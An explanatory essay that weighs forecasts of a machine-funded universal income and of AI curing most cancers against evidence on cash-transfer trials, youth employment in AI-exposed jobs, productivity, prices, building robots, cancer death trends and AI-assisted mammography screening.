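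Earnings might therefore fall by roughly 28 to 50 cents for each dollar of a $50,000 income. Paying every American adult that income would cost $13.5 trillion, so total earnings would fall by $3.8 trillion to $6.8 trillion. That is roughly 30% to 50% of the $13 trillion or so that Americans earn in wages and salaries each year, not counting benefits or self-employment income. This estimate assumes that people respond to the last dollar of a large payment as they do to the first dollar of a small one, and nobody knows whether they do. The drop could be larger, because winners in the Swedish study cut back more than their spouses did, and under a universal income both spouses would receive the payment.

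The tax would partly counteract this, because people who lose money to it may work more to make up the loss. Golosov et al. and Vivalt et al. both find that richer people adjust their work more when their income changes. But robot owners may have little paid work to increase.

### If machines can do the work

No trial has tested a high income paid to everyone in a rich country, funded by a new tax, during a shortage of jobs, and such a trial would be hard to run. A government could give 1,000 people $50,000 a year for life, but their neighbours would still go to work, and the recipients would be richer than those neighbours. *On the UBI Paper* points out that recipients in Texas and Illinois gained status as well as money, and that they would not have gained status if everyone had received the same amount.

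Whether people keep working also depends on what their neighbours do. Someone who quits alone has free afternoons while their friends are at the office, but if half of those friends quit too, there is more to do and less shame in not having a job. A trial that pays scattered individuals misses this effect, so it may underestimate how much less people would work if everyone were paid.

Today, such a fall reduces output. When a warehouse worker on $20 an hour goes home early, the economy loses roughly $20 of output an hour. The value of the worker's free time offsets part of that loss, but there are fewer goods to share and less tax to collect. Vivalt and colleagues put the lost tax at about 4 cents per dollar paid out. The figure is low because their recipients earned little and paid little tax. For the lottery winners, it was 10 cents.

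In Ellison's scenario, the cost could nearly disappear. If a robot can do a warehouse job for $5 an hour, the economy loses $5 an hour instead of $20 when the worker quits. A shortage of jobs also reduces the loss of output. In a town with 900 jobs and 1,000 people who want one, unemployed people with the same skills could replace 50 workers who quit, and the town would produce as much as before. And if the government taxed machines instead of wages, it would lose no revenue when people stopped working.

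All this depends on automation coming first. If a government paid everyone $50,000 while hospitals and building sites still needed people, a 30% fall in paid work would make the country poorer and shrink the tax base that funds the payments. People would also cut back most on unpleasant jobs, whether or not machines could do them. The results from Texas and Illinois are therefore a good reason not to introduce a high income before most work is automated, but a weak argument against having one afterward.

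### Purpose and mental health

Even if the economy doesn't need people to work, they might need jobs for their mental health. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009) combined hundreds of studies and found that 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of those with jobs. Poor mental health can lead to job loss, but the studies that followed people over time indicate that losing a job also worsens mental health.

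The cash trials show less harm. Recipients in Texas and Illinois worked less for three years, and their mental health was no worse than the control group's, but after the first year it was no better. Vivalt and colleagues also cite a study of lottery winners whose wellbeing improved permanently. But people who cut their hours in these studies chose to do so and could usually find another job, whereas someone whose occupation has disappeared doesn't have that choice.

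In Germany, the researchers measured recipients' sense of purpose, among other things. In a separate paper on the trial, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues report that recipients felt more in control of their lives, slept better and spent more time with friends. They suggest that cash improves wellbeing if it helps people take charge and change their lives. These results are encouraging, but they are limited evidence about people without work, since nearly all of the recipients kept working.

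Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) came closer to separating work from money, in camps for Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where jobs were very scarce. They offered some people simple paid work, gave others about the same amount of money without work, and paid a comparison group only a small fee. After two months, wellbeing had improved substantially among the workers but not among the people who got only money. Two thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay. Refugees with almost nothing else to do may need a job more than Americans with $50,000 a year and plenty of local clubs to join, but the result suggests that cash may not replace everything a job provides.

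Some of the harm of unemployment seems to come from the expectation that adults should work. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with their lives when their status changed from unemployed to retired, even though they still had no job and their days hardly changed. If machines did most of the work, being without a job might come to feel more like retirement than failure. That would take a change in attitudes as well as a monthly payment, and the comparison is imperfect because pensioners can look back on having worked.

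## Data on jobs, wages and prices

People in the cash experiments could usually find paid work if they wanted it, and in 2026 most people in rich countries still could. If the economy were moving towards the one Ellison describes, machines would be taking over work and goods would be getting cheaper. There is some sign that machines are taking over the work of office workers in their twenties, but hardly any that goods are getting cheaper.

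### How economists measure exposure to AI

Nobody counts the jobs lost to AI. According to Brookings, several prominent studies instead estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI and compare the scores with employment. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues built a widely used score from a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to rate whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which four count fully and two count half, scores 0.5.

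These scores cover only language models, so a bricklayer's score is close to zero however good robots become. A high score could mean either that AI will replace the worker or that it will help them.

### Young workers in the United States, France and Canada

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

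Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and there was no similar gap in base pay. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude mainly to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where they use it mainly as a helper.

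The gap is large for young workers but small relative to total employment. Of workers aged 22 to 25, 57% were in the two most exposed groups, so the gap equals about 12% of that age group's jobs. Because the age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, AI would have removed at most about 1.2% of all jobs at these firms, even if it caused the whole gap.

AI may not have caused the whole gap. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler blame remote work, which may make employers less willing to train beginners. They examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports that the AI effect largely disappeared once the pair accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations, as well as education,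 by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in job growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Education | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

The last figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true value could be zero. Education matters most because jobs exposed to AI tend to employ graduates, so a slump in graduate hiring for any other reason would look like an effect of AI. But if firms want fewer graduates because of AI, adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They also warn that the gap is smaller in national surveys, and that exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged for a time during the pandemic.

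In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in France. They used records of permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. A language model scored more than 1,500 occupations for exposure to AI, based partly on how much expertise, physical presence and human contact each task needs. Translators and journalists were among the most exposed. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations. The difference is smaller for older workers, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

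The 28% fall is in hiring, so it can't be compared directly with the American figure. Young people in exposed French jobs also left them 23% less often. With both changes, a firm with 100 young employees that used to hire 20 and lose 20 each year would hire 14.4 and lose 15.4, so its young staff would shrink by only one a year. The harm falls on people still looking for a first job. Bergeaud and colleagues found that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

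By contrast, a Statistics Canada study in November 2026 found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) finds that the weakness in the youth job market is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in places like shops and restaurants, where a language model can do little of the work.

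A general slump like this makes an AI effect harder to detect, but doesn't rule one out. The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, although people in those occupations don't lose or leave their jobs more often than others. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* adds that hiring for coding-heavy jobs has fallen sharply. The three countries therefore differ less than the headlines suggest. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career in office work, while overall employment has held up.

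Company announcements are poor evidence of whether AI is causing job cuts. The economist Ilian Mihov says technology companies that hired too many people during and after the pandemic are using AI as an excuse for layoffs. Such overhiring may also explain some of Oracle's job cuts.

### Output and productivity

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the building boom. The effect is small because the United States imports most of the equipment. If a company buys $100 of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so GDP stays the same.

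Rising share prices have made Americans richer and more willing to spend. Furman estimates that the AI stock market boom and the data centres together have raised GDP by about 0.6% and cut the unemployment rate by 0.3 percentage points. Much of this would reverse if AI shares fell.

The French statistics office, Insee (2026), attributes a third of US growth in 2025 to digital investment. Its figure looks far larger than Furman's partly because it covers business investment in digital services and infrastructure generally, and probably because it counts that investment before subtracting imports. Furman also allows for the Federal Reserve raising interest rates to keep inflation down. Higher rates reduce other investment, including housing, so the AI boom may be making it slightly harder to build houses for now.

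All of that is extra spending, whereas Ellison's abundance requires higher productivity, meaning more output from each hour of work. Furman sees some signs of it in the data but calls them "debatable and not large". *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026) reports that in July he said US productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point in total. Productivity rose by about 14% in those years, so AI would account for roughly one thirtieth of the increase.

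Mihov doubts even that, and calculates that the economy has been using its workers and equipment less and less efficiently in 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve staff (2026) also find small effects so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

Furman is nonetheless optimistic. He expects AI to raise productivity growth from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, but not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Output per hour doubles in 47 years at 1.5% growth and in 28 years at 2.5%. A universal high income of $50,000 looked affordable only in an economy twice as large as today's, with a much larger share of income going to capital. On Furman's forecast, the doubling would take almost three decades, though many of the people who heard Ellison speak would live to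 see it.

### The labour share and the tax base

Labour's share of output has fallen, as Ellison's forecast implies it should. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The figure covers non-farm businesses but not government, so it is lower than labour's share of the whole economy.

Labour's share of income was above 60% in 2000, and much of its fall since then came before ChatGPT existed. Economists have blamed foreign competition, the growing power of large companies and older kinds of automation. AI may be adding to the decline, though a quarterly figure can't isolate its effect. The most favourable version of the high-income calculation requires capital to receive about 70% of income. At the average pace since 2000, reaching that share would take more than half a century.

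Governments still depend heavily on taxing work. In the year to September 2025, individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in about 84% of the US federal government's $5.2 trillion of revenue, compared with 86% in 2019. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and capital gains, so the share from taxes on work alone is closer to two thirds. In the European Union, taxes on labour raise about half of all tax revenue. Ellison is right that these governments would be in trouble if wages disappeared, but there is little sign of that in their revenue yet.

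### Prices

The prices of things that machines can make or copy have been falling for decades, while services that need people have become more expensive. The economist Mark Perry's chart of official US price data covers January 2000 to June 2022, ending shortly before ChatGPT's release. Overall, prices rose by about 74%. Software prices fell by about 70% after adjusting for quality improvements, while housing prices rose by about 80% and hospital prices roughly tripled.

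Higher service prices fit Baumol's cost disease, which Baumol illustrated with the string quartet. Suppose a factory worker on $20 an hour makes ten chairs an hour, so each chair costs $2 in labour. If new machines double both output and pay, a chair still costs $2 in labour, but an hour with a carer who also earned $20 costs $40 once the carer's pay doubles to match. Workers whose pay has doubled can afford this, but somebody living on a fixed government payment can't.

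The pattern had changed little by autumn 2025. In the year to September, US prices rose by 3.0% overall, housing costs by 3.6% and medical services by 3.9%. Planning rules and scarce land also raise housing costs, and AI does not remove either.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. But Carollo and colleagues find that data centres have driven up the prices of some of the things they need, such as memory chips.

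Cheap AI doesn't automatically make goods cheaper. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two thirds used generative AI, and 31% of those had already seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains over the next three years but did not expect to cut their selling prices significantly. If they are right, the savings will go to owners or staff first. Competition may force prices down later if some firms undercut their rivals.

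### Robots on building sites

Construction is a hard test of Ellison's forecast because the industry's productivity has fallen. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found in 2023 that output per American construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, even after they checked the statistics for errors.

Robots on building sites today mostly do single tasks, such as printing floor plans onto concrete, tying steel bars or finishing plasterboard. SAM, an American bricklaying robot, can lay about 3,000 bricks a day according to its maker, compared with about 500 for a bricklayer. It has sold for around $500,000 and needs people to load it and tidy the joints. If it works 100 days a year for five years, it costs $1,000 a day. Two helpers at $40 an hour add $640 for an eight-hour day, bringing the total to $1,640. Six bricklayers at the same rate would cost $1,920, so the robot saves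 15%. The saving would rise to 41% with 200 days of work a year, but the builder would need enough long, straight walls to keep the robot working that often.

There is little measured data on the cost of building with robots. In 2018, Borja García de Soto and colleagues compared a robot with conventional builders on a concrete wall. They found that the robot was more economical for complex, curved shapes but not for a plain straight wall, the kind most houses have.

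ICON has used 3D printers to build the walls of about 100 houses in Georgetown, Texas. The company says that one crew and a robot replaced as many as five crews. But people still did the foundations, roofs, wiring and plumbing, and the houses sold for roughly $450,000 to $600,000, far from an 80% discount. In the builders' survey used for the house calculation, framing, including the roof, made up about 17% of construction costs, or 11% of the price, so robots would have to do much more than build walls to make houses cheap.

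### Early adoption, and the case for labour shortages

Most of these figures describe an economy that has barely begun to use AI. The French hiring data end in March 2026 and the American payroll data in June, before some of the year's most impressive AI results. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Furman thinks perhaps 10% have learned to get large gains from it, while others are temporarily less productive because their staff spend time experimenting. He would expect productivity to rise as more firms learned to use the models, even if the models stopped improving.

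Electricity had a similar delay. American cities had power stations in the 1880s, but factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s, after owners had replaced buildings designed around a single steam engine. Software spreads faster than factories can be rebuilt, so the wait for AI should be shorter. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, considers it too early to measure AI's total effect on employment. The data so far are therefore good evidence against the claim that the shift has already happened, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s.

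If the shift comes, it might not reduce demand for workers. Some people, including Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, expect AI to cause labour shortages. When AI makes a service cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the work still done by humans requires more workers than before. For example, if AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan and doctors order three times as many scans in response, hospitals need 50% more radiologist hours. Mihov says demand for radiologists has gone up, although many people expected AI to make them useless.

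Employers have mixed expectations about AI and employment. In a euro-area survey, Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster workforce growth, but this could be because successful firms both hire more and buy more AI. The French firms that Genre and Parpais studied, however, expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

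Bezos's argument depends on people remaining necessary for some part of the work. If AI could read a scan, take responsibility for the diagnosis and explain it to the patient, even three times as many scans would require no radiologists. But as long as he is right, wages and the taxes on them will hold up, and governments will have less need for a machine-labour tax or a universal income.

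## Cancer statistics and the five-to-ten-year forecast

The US cancer death rate has fallen by about 1.5% a year since 2001. At that pace, it would be 14% lower in 2036 than in 2026. For the rate to halve by then, it would have to fall by 6.7% a year. Past trends can't rule out such a sudden break.

### Four claims to check

"Most cancers will disappear" could mean that far fewer people get cancer, that far fewer die of it, that doctors know how to cure most types, or that they cure most patients. The table sets a threshold for each reading to count as true. The American figures come from *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026), the American Cancer Society's yearly summary. Rates are per 100,000 people and adjusted for age, as if the population had the same mix of ages every year.

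| Reading | US figure now | Pass mark | Test of the 2031 deadline | Test of the 2036 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer new cases | 461 a year | 230 | Data due early 2035 | Data due early 2040 |
| Fewer deaths | About 135 a year | 68 | Data due early 2034 | Data due early 2039 |
| Most types curable in principle | No single figure | Trials that cure nearly all patients in 18 of 34 types | Patients treated by October 2026 | Patients treated by October 2031 |
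| Most patients cured in practice | 70% alive after five years | 85% | Data due early 2040 | Data due early 2045 |

The dates assume that cancer statistics will continue to be published with the same delay as now. The summary published in January 2026 covered deaths up to 2023 and new cases up to 2022. Provisional death counts come out much sooner, so a collapse in deaths would be visible within months. The table also assumes that the death rate, which was 141 in 2023, has kept falling by 1.5% a year since.

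Ellison's forecast looks weakest if it means fewer new cases. According to Siegel and colleagues, the American rate of new cases rose by 0.2% a year in the decade to 2022. The rate has been stable in men since 2013 and has risen slowly in women, as the National Cancer Institute's *Annual Report to the Nation* (2025) also found. In South Korea, *Shifting Cancer Landscapes in Korea* projects 14% more new cases in 2030 than in 2023. Of the 24 types it covers, only liver and cervical cancer are projected to become less common, and vaccines exist against viruses that cause both.

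The third reading requires cures for at least 18 of the 34 cancer types that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), uses in its global estimates. The cures would have to work on advanced disease, because the claim is already nearly true of cancer that has not spread. Among Americans, 92% of patients whose tumour has not spread survive for five years, compared with 35% of those whose cancer has reached distant organs. Surviving five years is not always a cure, since some breast cancers return after ten, but a trial should show at least that. To show it by October 2031, doctors must have treated the patients by October 2026, the month of Ellison's talk, so on this reading his earlier deadline depends on treatments that patients were already receiving.

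Most American cancer patients already survive at least five years after diagnosis, so the threshold for the fourth reading has to be well above 50%. At 85%, half of the patients who now die within five years would survive that long. Five-year survival rose from 63% in the mid-1990s to 70% for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, and at that pace another 15 points would take nearly 50 years. Lead-time bias can also inflate the survival rate, so the death rate remains the fairest single test.

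### How fast deaths are falling

The US cancer death rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen by 34% by 2023. Siegel and colleagues calculate that this decline averted 4.8 million deaths, and they attribute it mainly to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. They still expect 2,114,850 new cases and 626,140 deaths in 2026.

To halve a rate in *n* years, it has to fall each year by:

yearly fall = 1 − 0.5^(1/*n*)

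The next table compares the results for ten years (6.7%) and five years (12.9%) with what has happened in the United States.

| Yearly fall in the death rate | Total after 5 years | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (all cancers since 2001) | 7% | 14% |
| 4.1% (lung cancer, 2013–2023) | 19% | 34% |
| 5.9% (melanoma, 2013–2017) | 26% | 46% |
| 6.7% | 29% | 50% |
| 12.9% | 50% | 75% |

Deaths from melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, fell fastest over a four-year period after new drugs for advanced disease arrived. If deaths from every cancer fell that fast for ten years, Ellison's prediction would narrowly fail. But the fall in melanoma deaths slowed to 1.2% a year after 2017, probably because the patients the new drugs could help were already getting them by then. None of the major cancers that Siegel and colleagues track has had a period since 1975 when deaths fell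 as fast as 6.7% a year.

The overall rate has changed at almost the same pace since 2001, although doctors gained dozens of new targeted drugs and immunotherapies in that time. That is a reason to doubt that a few more breakthroughs would change the pace much. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a technology that produced breakthroughs for many cancers at once, and nearly all of these data predate today's AI.

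Some groups have done better. *Cancer mortality projections through 2026 among young adults* projects that death rates among people aged 25 to 49 in the European Union will be 17% lower for men and 13% lower for women in 2026 than in 2019–2021. That is a fall of about 3% a year for men and 2.4% for women, still less than half the rate Ellison's prediction requires, and most people who die of cancer are much older.

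#### More old people

In the United States, 60% of cancer patients are 65 or older at diagnosis. The cancer death rate fell by 1.5% in 2023, but 4,981 more people died of cancer than the year before because the population had grown and aged. If population growth and ageing add 2% a year to deaths until 2036, halving the death rate by then would leave about 380,000 deaths a year, 39% fewer than now. To halve the number of deaths by 2036, the rate would have to fall by 8.5% a year.

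The same pressure exists worldwide. In *Global cancer statistics 2024*, Sung, Filho and colleagues (2026) put the total at 20.6 million new cases and 9.8 million deaths in 2024, and project 34.4 million new cases in 2050. UICC, an international union of cancer organisations, gives a projection of 17.5 million deaths for the same year in *IARC releases GLOBOCAN 2024* (2026). In the same piece, IARC's Freddie Bray says rates would have to fall by 2% a year just to keep the numbers where they are, and "we are nowhere near that".

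These projections are not evidence against Ellison, because they assume that rates at each age stay constant, as if medicine made no further progress. *Global, regional, and national burden of 34 cancer groups across 204 countries* allows for changing rates and projects that deaths will fall to 7.8 million by 2050. That looks too optimistic, because it also projects a 30% fall in the age-adjusted death rate, and taking 30% off IARC's 17.5 million leaves about 12 million. Even so, its projected death rate falls by only 1.2% a year.

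### Where progress is fast and where it is slow

| Cancer (US) | Expected deaths, 2026 | Five-year survival, mid-1990s | Five-year survival, 2015–2021 | Yearly change in death rate, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 124,990 | 15% | 28% | −4.1% |
| Bowel | 55,230 | 61% | 65% | −1.3% |
| Pancreas | 52,740 | 4% | 13% | +0.1% |
| Breast (women) | 42,140 | 87% | 92% | −1.2% |
| Prostate | 36,320 | 97% | 98% | −0.6% |
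| Liver | 30,980 | 7% | 22% | 0.0% |
| Womb (excluding cervix) | 14,450 | 84% | 81% | +1.6% |
| Melanoma | 8,510 | 91% | 95% | −2.8% |

The first six cancers in the table cause 55% of American cancer deaths, so curing every other type would still leave more than half of those deaths.

Lung cancer has contributed most to the overall fall, and much of that is due to people giving up cigarettes. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023. Treatment has also helped, especially in the past decade. Five-year survival for lung cancer that has spread to distant organs has risen from 2%, but it is still only 10%.

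A breakthrough would be most welcome in pancreatic cancer, where five-year survival has tripled since the mid-1990s but the death rate has hardly moved. Part of the improvement in survival is illusory, because scans now detect more neuroendocrine tumours, a rarer kind that 72% of patients survive for five years, compared with 8% for the common ductal kind. Their share of pancreatic cases has risen from 4% to 10%, which at today's survival rates would alone add about four of the nine percentage points gained. About three quarters of patients in rich countries already have locally advanced or metastatic disease at diagnosis, often because it caused no clear symptoms earlier.

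### Many diseases, and tumours that adapt

The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) defines cancer as "a group of diseases", and even a single row of the table above includes several. The most common kind of womb cancer has a five-year survival of about 90%, compared with 58% for the more aggressive kinds. The aggressive kinds have become a larger share of cases, so overall survival for womb cancer has fallen even though treatment has improved. A drug that works on one kind of cancer may not work on another in the same organ.

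Tumours also change during treatment. A tumour one centimetre across contains very roughly a billion cells. Suppose one cell in ten million has, by chance, a mutation that protects it from a drug. The drug kills all the others and the tumour vanishes from the scan, but 100 cells survive. If their number doubles every month, there are a billion again in about two years, and the drug doesn't work against them.

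A second drug that works in a different way could prevent this. If one cell in ten million resists each drug, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in 100 trillion resists both. A tumour of a billion cells would probably contain none. But a patient whose cancer has spread may have a thousand times as many cells, a single mutation can sometimes defeat both drugs, and the combined side effects of several drugs may be more than the patient can bear. AI could greatly help to find combinations that avoid these problems, but it would have to find them separately for many diseases.

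### Delays that a discovery does not remove

Most cancers start long before anyone notices them. In 2010 Shinichi Yachida and colleagues used the mutations in seven patients' pancreatic tumours to estimate that at least ten years passed between the first mutation and the first true cancer cell, and at least five more before the cancer could spread. The patients died about two years after that on average. By this estimate, most of the people who will die of pancreatic cancer in 2036 already carry its first mutation. It is too late to prevent that mutation, but doctors would have years to find the growth if they had a good enough test.

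Prevention takes even longer to have an effect. Lung cancer deaths among American men peaked in 1990, a quarter of a century after smoking began to decline. A girl vaccinated against cervical cancer at 12 in 2026 will be 22 in 2036, and more than half of American cases occur in women aged 50 or older.

A new treatment can work faster, but people who are already very ill may still die. Suppose a country has 40,000 cancer deaths a year, 8,000 from each of the last five years' diagnoses, and a cure arrives that works only if patients get it soon after diagnosis. Deaths would fall to 32,000 in the first year, 24,000 in the second and 16,000 in the third. To halve deaths in 2031, every hospital in that country would have to be using the cure by the start of 2029, after years of drug trials. A cure that also worked on advanced disease would mostly remove this delay, so Ellison's dates depend heavily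 on treatments for patients whose cancer has already spread.

### Three rapid successes

The best argument for Ellison is that some cancers have gone from deadly to treatable, or become rare, within one working life. About half of American children with leukaemia survived for five years in the mid-1970s, compared with 89% now. Doctors achieved this largely by improving combinations of drugs they already had, which is the sort of search that AI could speed up. But it took decades. The death rate for all childhood cancers fell by two thirds between 1970 and 2023, or about 2% a year.

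Chronic myeloid leukaemia, the form that imatinib treats, changed faster. US regulators approved the drug in 2001, and Andreas Hochhaus and colleagues reported in 2017 that 83% of the patients who started on it in its main trial were alive after ten years. People who were already ill could take it, so there was no need to wait for a new generation. Siegel and colleagues still expect 9,650 new American cases in 2026, but most patients can now expect a nearly normal lifespan.

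Vaccination is preventing cases of cervical cancer. England began vaccinating girls in 2008 against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. Milena Falcaro and colleagues found in 2021 that women offered the vaccine at 12 or 13 had 87% less cervical cancer than earlier generations at the same age. Those offered it were still in their twenties, when the disease is rare, so the full benefit will take decades to appear.

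These examples are good evidence that progress against a cancer can be fast once researchers find its weakness. But childhood leukaemia, chronic myeloid leukaemia and cervical cancer together make up less than 2% of new American cancer cases. Cervical cancer and chronic myeloid leukaemia also have unusually simple causes, one virus and one genetic fault respectively. Ellison's prediction requires similar success against lung, bowel and pancreatic cancer, where researchers have looked for weaknesses for decades and mostly found partial ones.

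### Treatment for everyone

Ellison promised that patients everywhere would benefit, and according to Or-El's summary of the speech, he also expects drugs to become cheaper and easier to get. Today a patient's chances of surviving cancer depend heavily on where they live. WHO and IARC's *WHO calls for urgent action* (2026) reports that 87% of women with breast cancer in rich countries survive at least five years, compared with about 42% in the poorest. According to The ASCO Post's *American Cancer Society Reports Latest Global Cancer Statistics*, women in Western Africa are half as likely as women in Australia and New Zealand to get breast cancer but twice as likely to die of it.

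The availability of drugs is part of the reason. The 20 most important cancer medicines are available 68% to 94% of the time in rich countries, depending on the medicine, and 9% to 54% of the time in poorer ones. Fewer than one country in three includes cancer care in the health services it guarantees to everyone. Distance also matters, because a cheap drug is little use to a woman who lives a day's journey from anyone who can diagnose her.

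Older discoveries have spread unevenly. HPV vaccines have existed since 2006, yet only 31% of girls worldwide had received a dose by 2024, up from 17% in 2019. Hepatitis C, a major cause of liver cancer, has been curable with tablets for about a decade, but Sung and colleagues note that by 2019 health services had diagnosed only 21% of infected people and treated 13%. Egypt did far better, screening nearly 50 million people in seven months from October 2018 and giving those infected cheap, locally made drugs. A poor country can therefore deliver a cure quickly if the treatment is simple and the government makes it a priority, but few cancer treatments are yet as simple as a course of tablets.

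Many cancer deaths could be avoided without any new discovery. Sung and colleagues cite an estimate that 48% of the world's cancer deaths are avoidable, 33% through prevention and 15% through earlier detection and better access to treatment. In sub-Saharan Africa the share is over 60%. But governments have been slow to use what already works. According to McCabe Centre's *WHO releases 2026 Global Status Report on Cancer* (2026), only 12 countries are on course to cut premature cancer deaths by a third between 2015 and 2030, which requires a fall of just 2.7% a year.

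It may be hard to tell whether Ellison's worldwide promise has come true. UICC reports that only one country in four has reliable data on cancer deaths. IARC has to rely on estimates for the rest, and its figures for 2024 are largely extrapolations from data collected before 2020. If deaths in Nigeria or Bangladesh fell by half in 2031, the official estimates might not reflect it for years.

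## Trials of AI in cancer screening, diagnosis and surgery

Ellison expects AI to find tumours sooner and robots to cut them out more precisely, and doctors have already tested parts of both ideas on patients. In randomised trials, AI has helped doctors find more cancers with less work. No trial has yet shown that AI reduces cancer deaths, and the largest trial of a blood test for many cancers missed its main goal.

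### Mammography

The best trial of AI in cancer screening so far is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In the AI group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists decided which women to call back.

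The table combines results from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, with later counts of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next screening is due. False alarms are call-backs that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis.

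| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers, raised almost the same number of false alarms and did 44% fewer readings. The lighter workload is valuable in itself because breast radiologists are scarce.

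Interval cancers are a better measure of whether patients benefit, because they are the ones screening missed and they tend to be aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had designed the trial to check that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result met that standard. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging but also uncertain.

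Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% (262 of 355) without AI to 80.5% (338 of 420) with it. The totals include every cancer found at screening or in the following two years. But the AI group had 65 more cancers, although random assignment had made the two groups nearly identical at the start. AI helped find 76 more cancers at screening, and only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused the women any problems.

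### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have harmed the patient, because it grows too slowly or the patient will die of something else first. Doctors usually can't tell which cancers these are, so they treat nearly all of them, and some patients suffer from surgery or drugs they did not need.

Overdiagnosis also raises survival rates without saving anyone. Suppose 100 people in a town get cancer and 50 of them are alive five years later. A new scan then finds harmless cancers in 50 more people, who all survive. Now 100 out of 150 patients survive, so the five-year rate rises from 50% to 67%, but the same 50 people die. This adds to lead-time bias, which occurs because earlier diagnosis means survival is measured from an earlier date.

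In South Korea, many people added an ultrasound scan of the thyroid to their health check. Hyeong Sik Ahn and colleagues reported in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses had risen fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011, while deaths hardly changed. Most people diagnosed had all or part of the thyroid removed, and many need hormone tablets for life.

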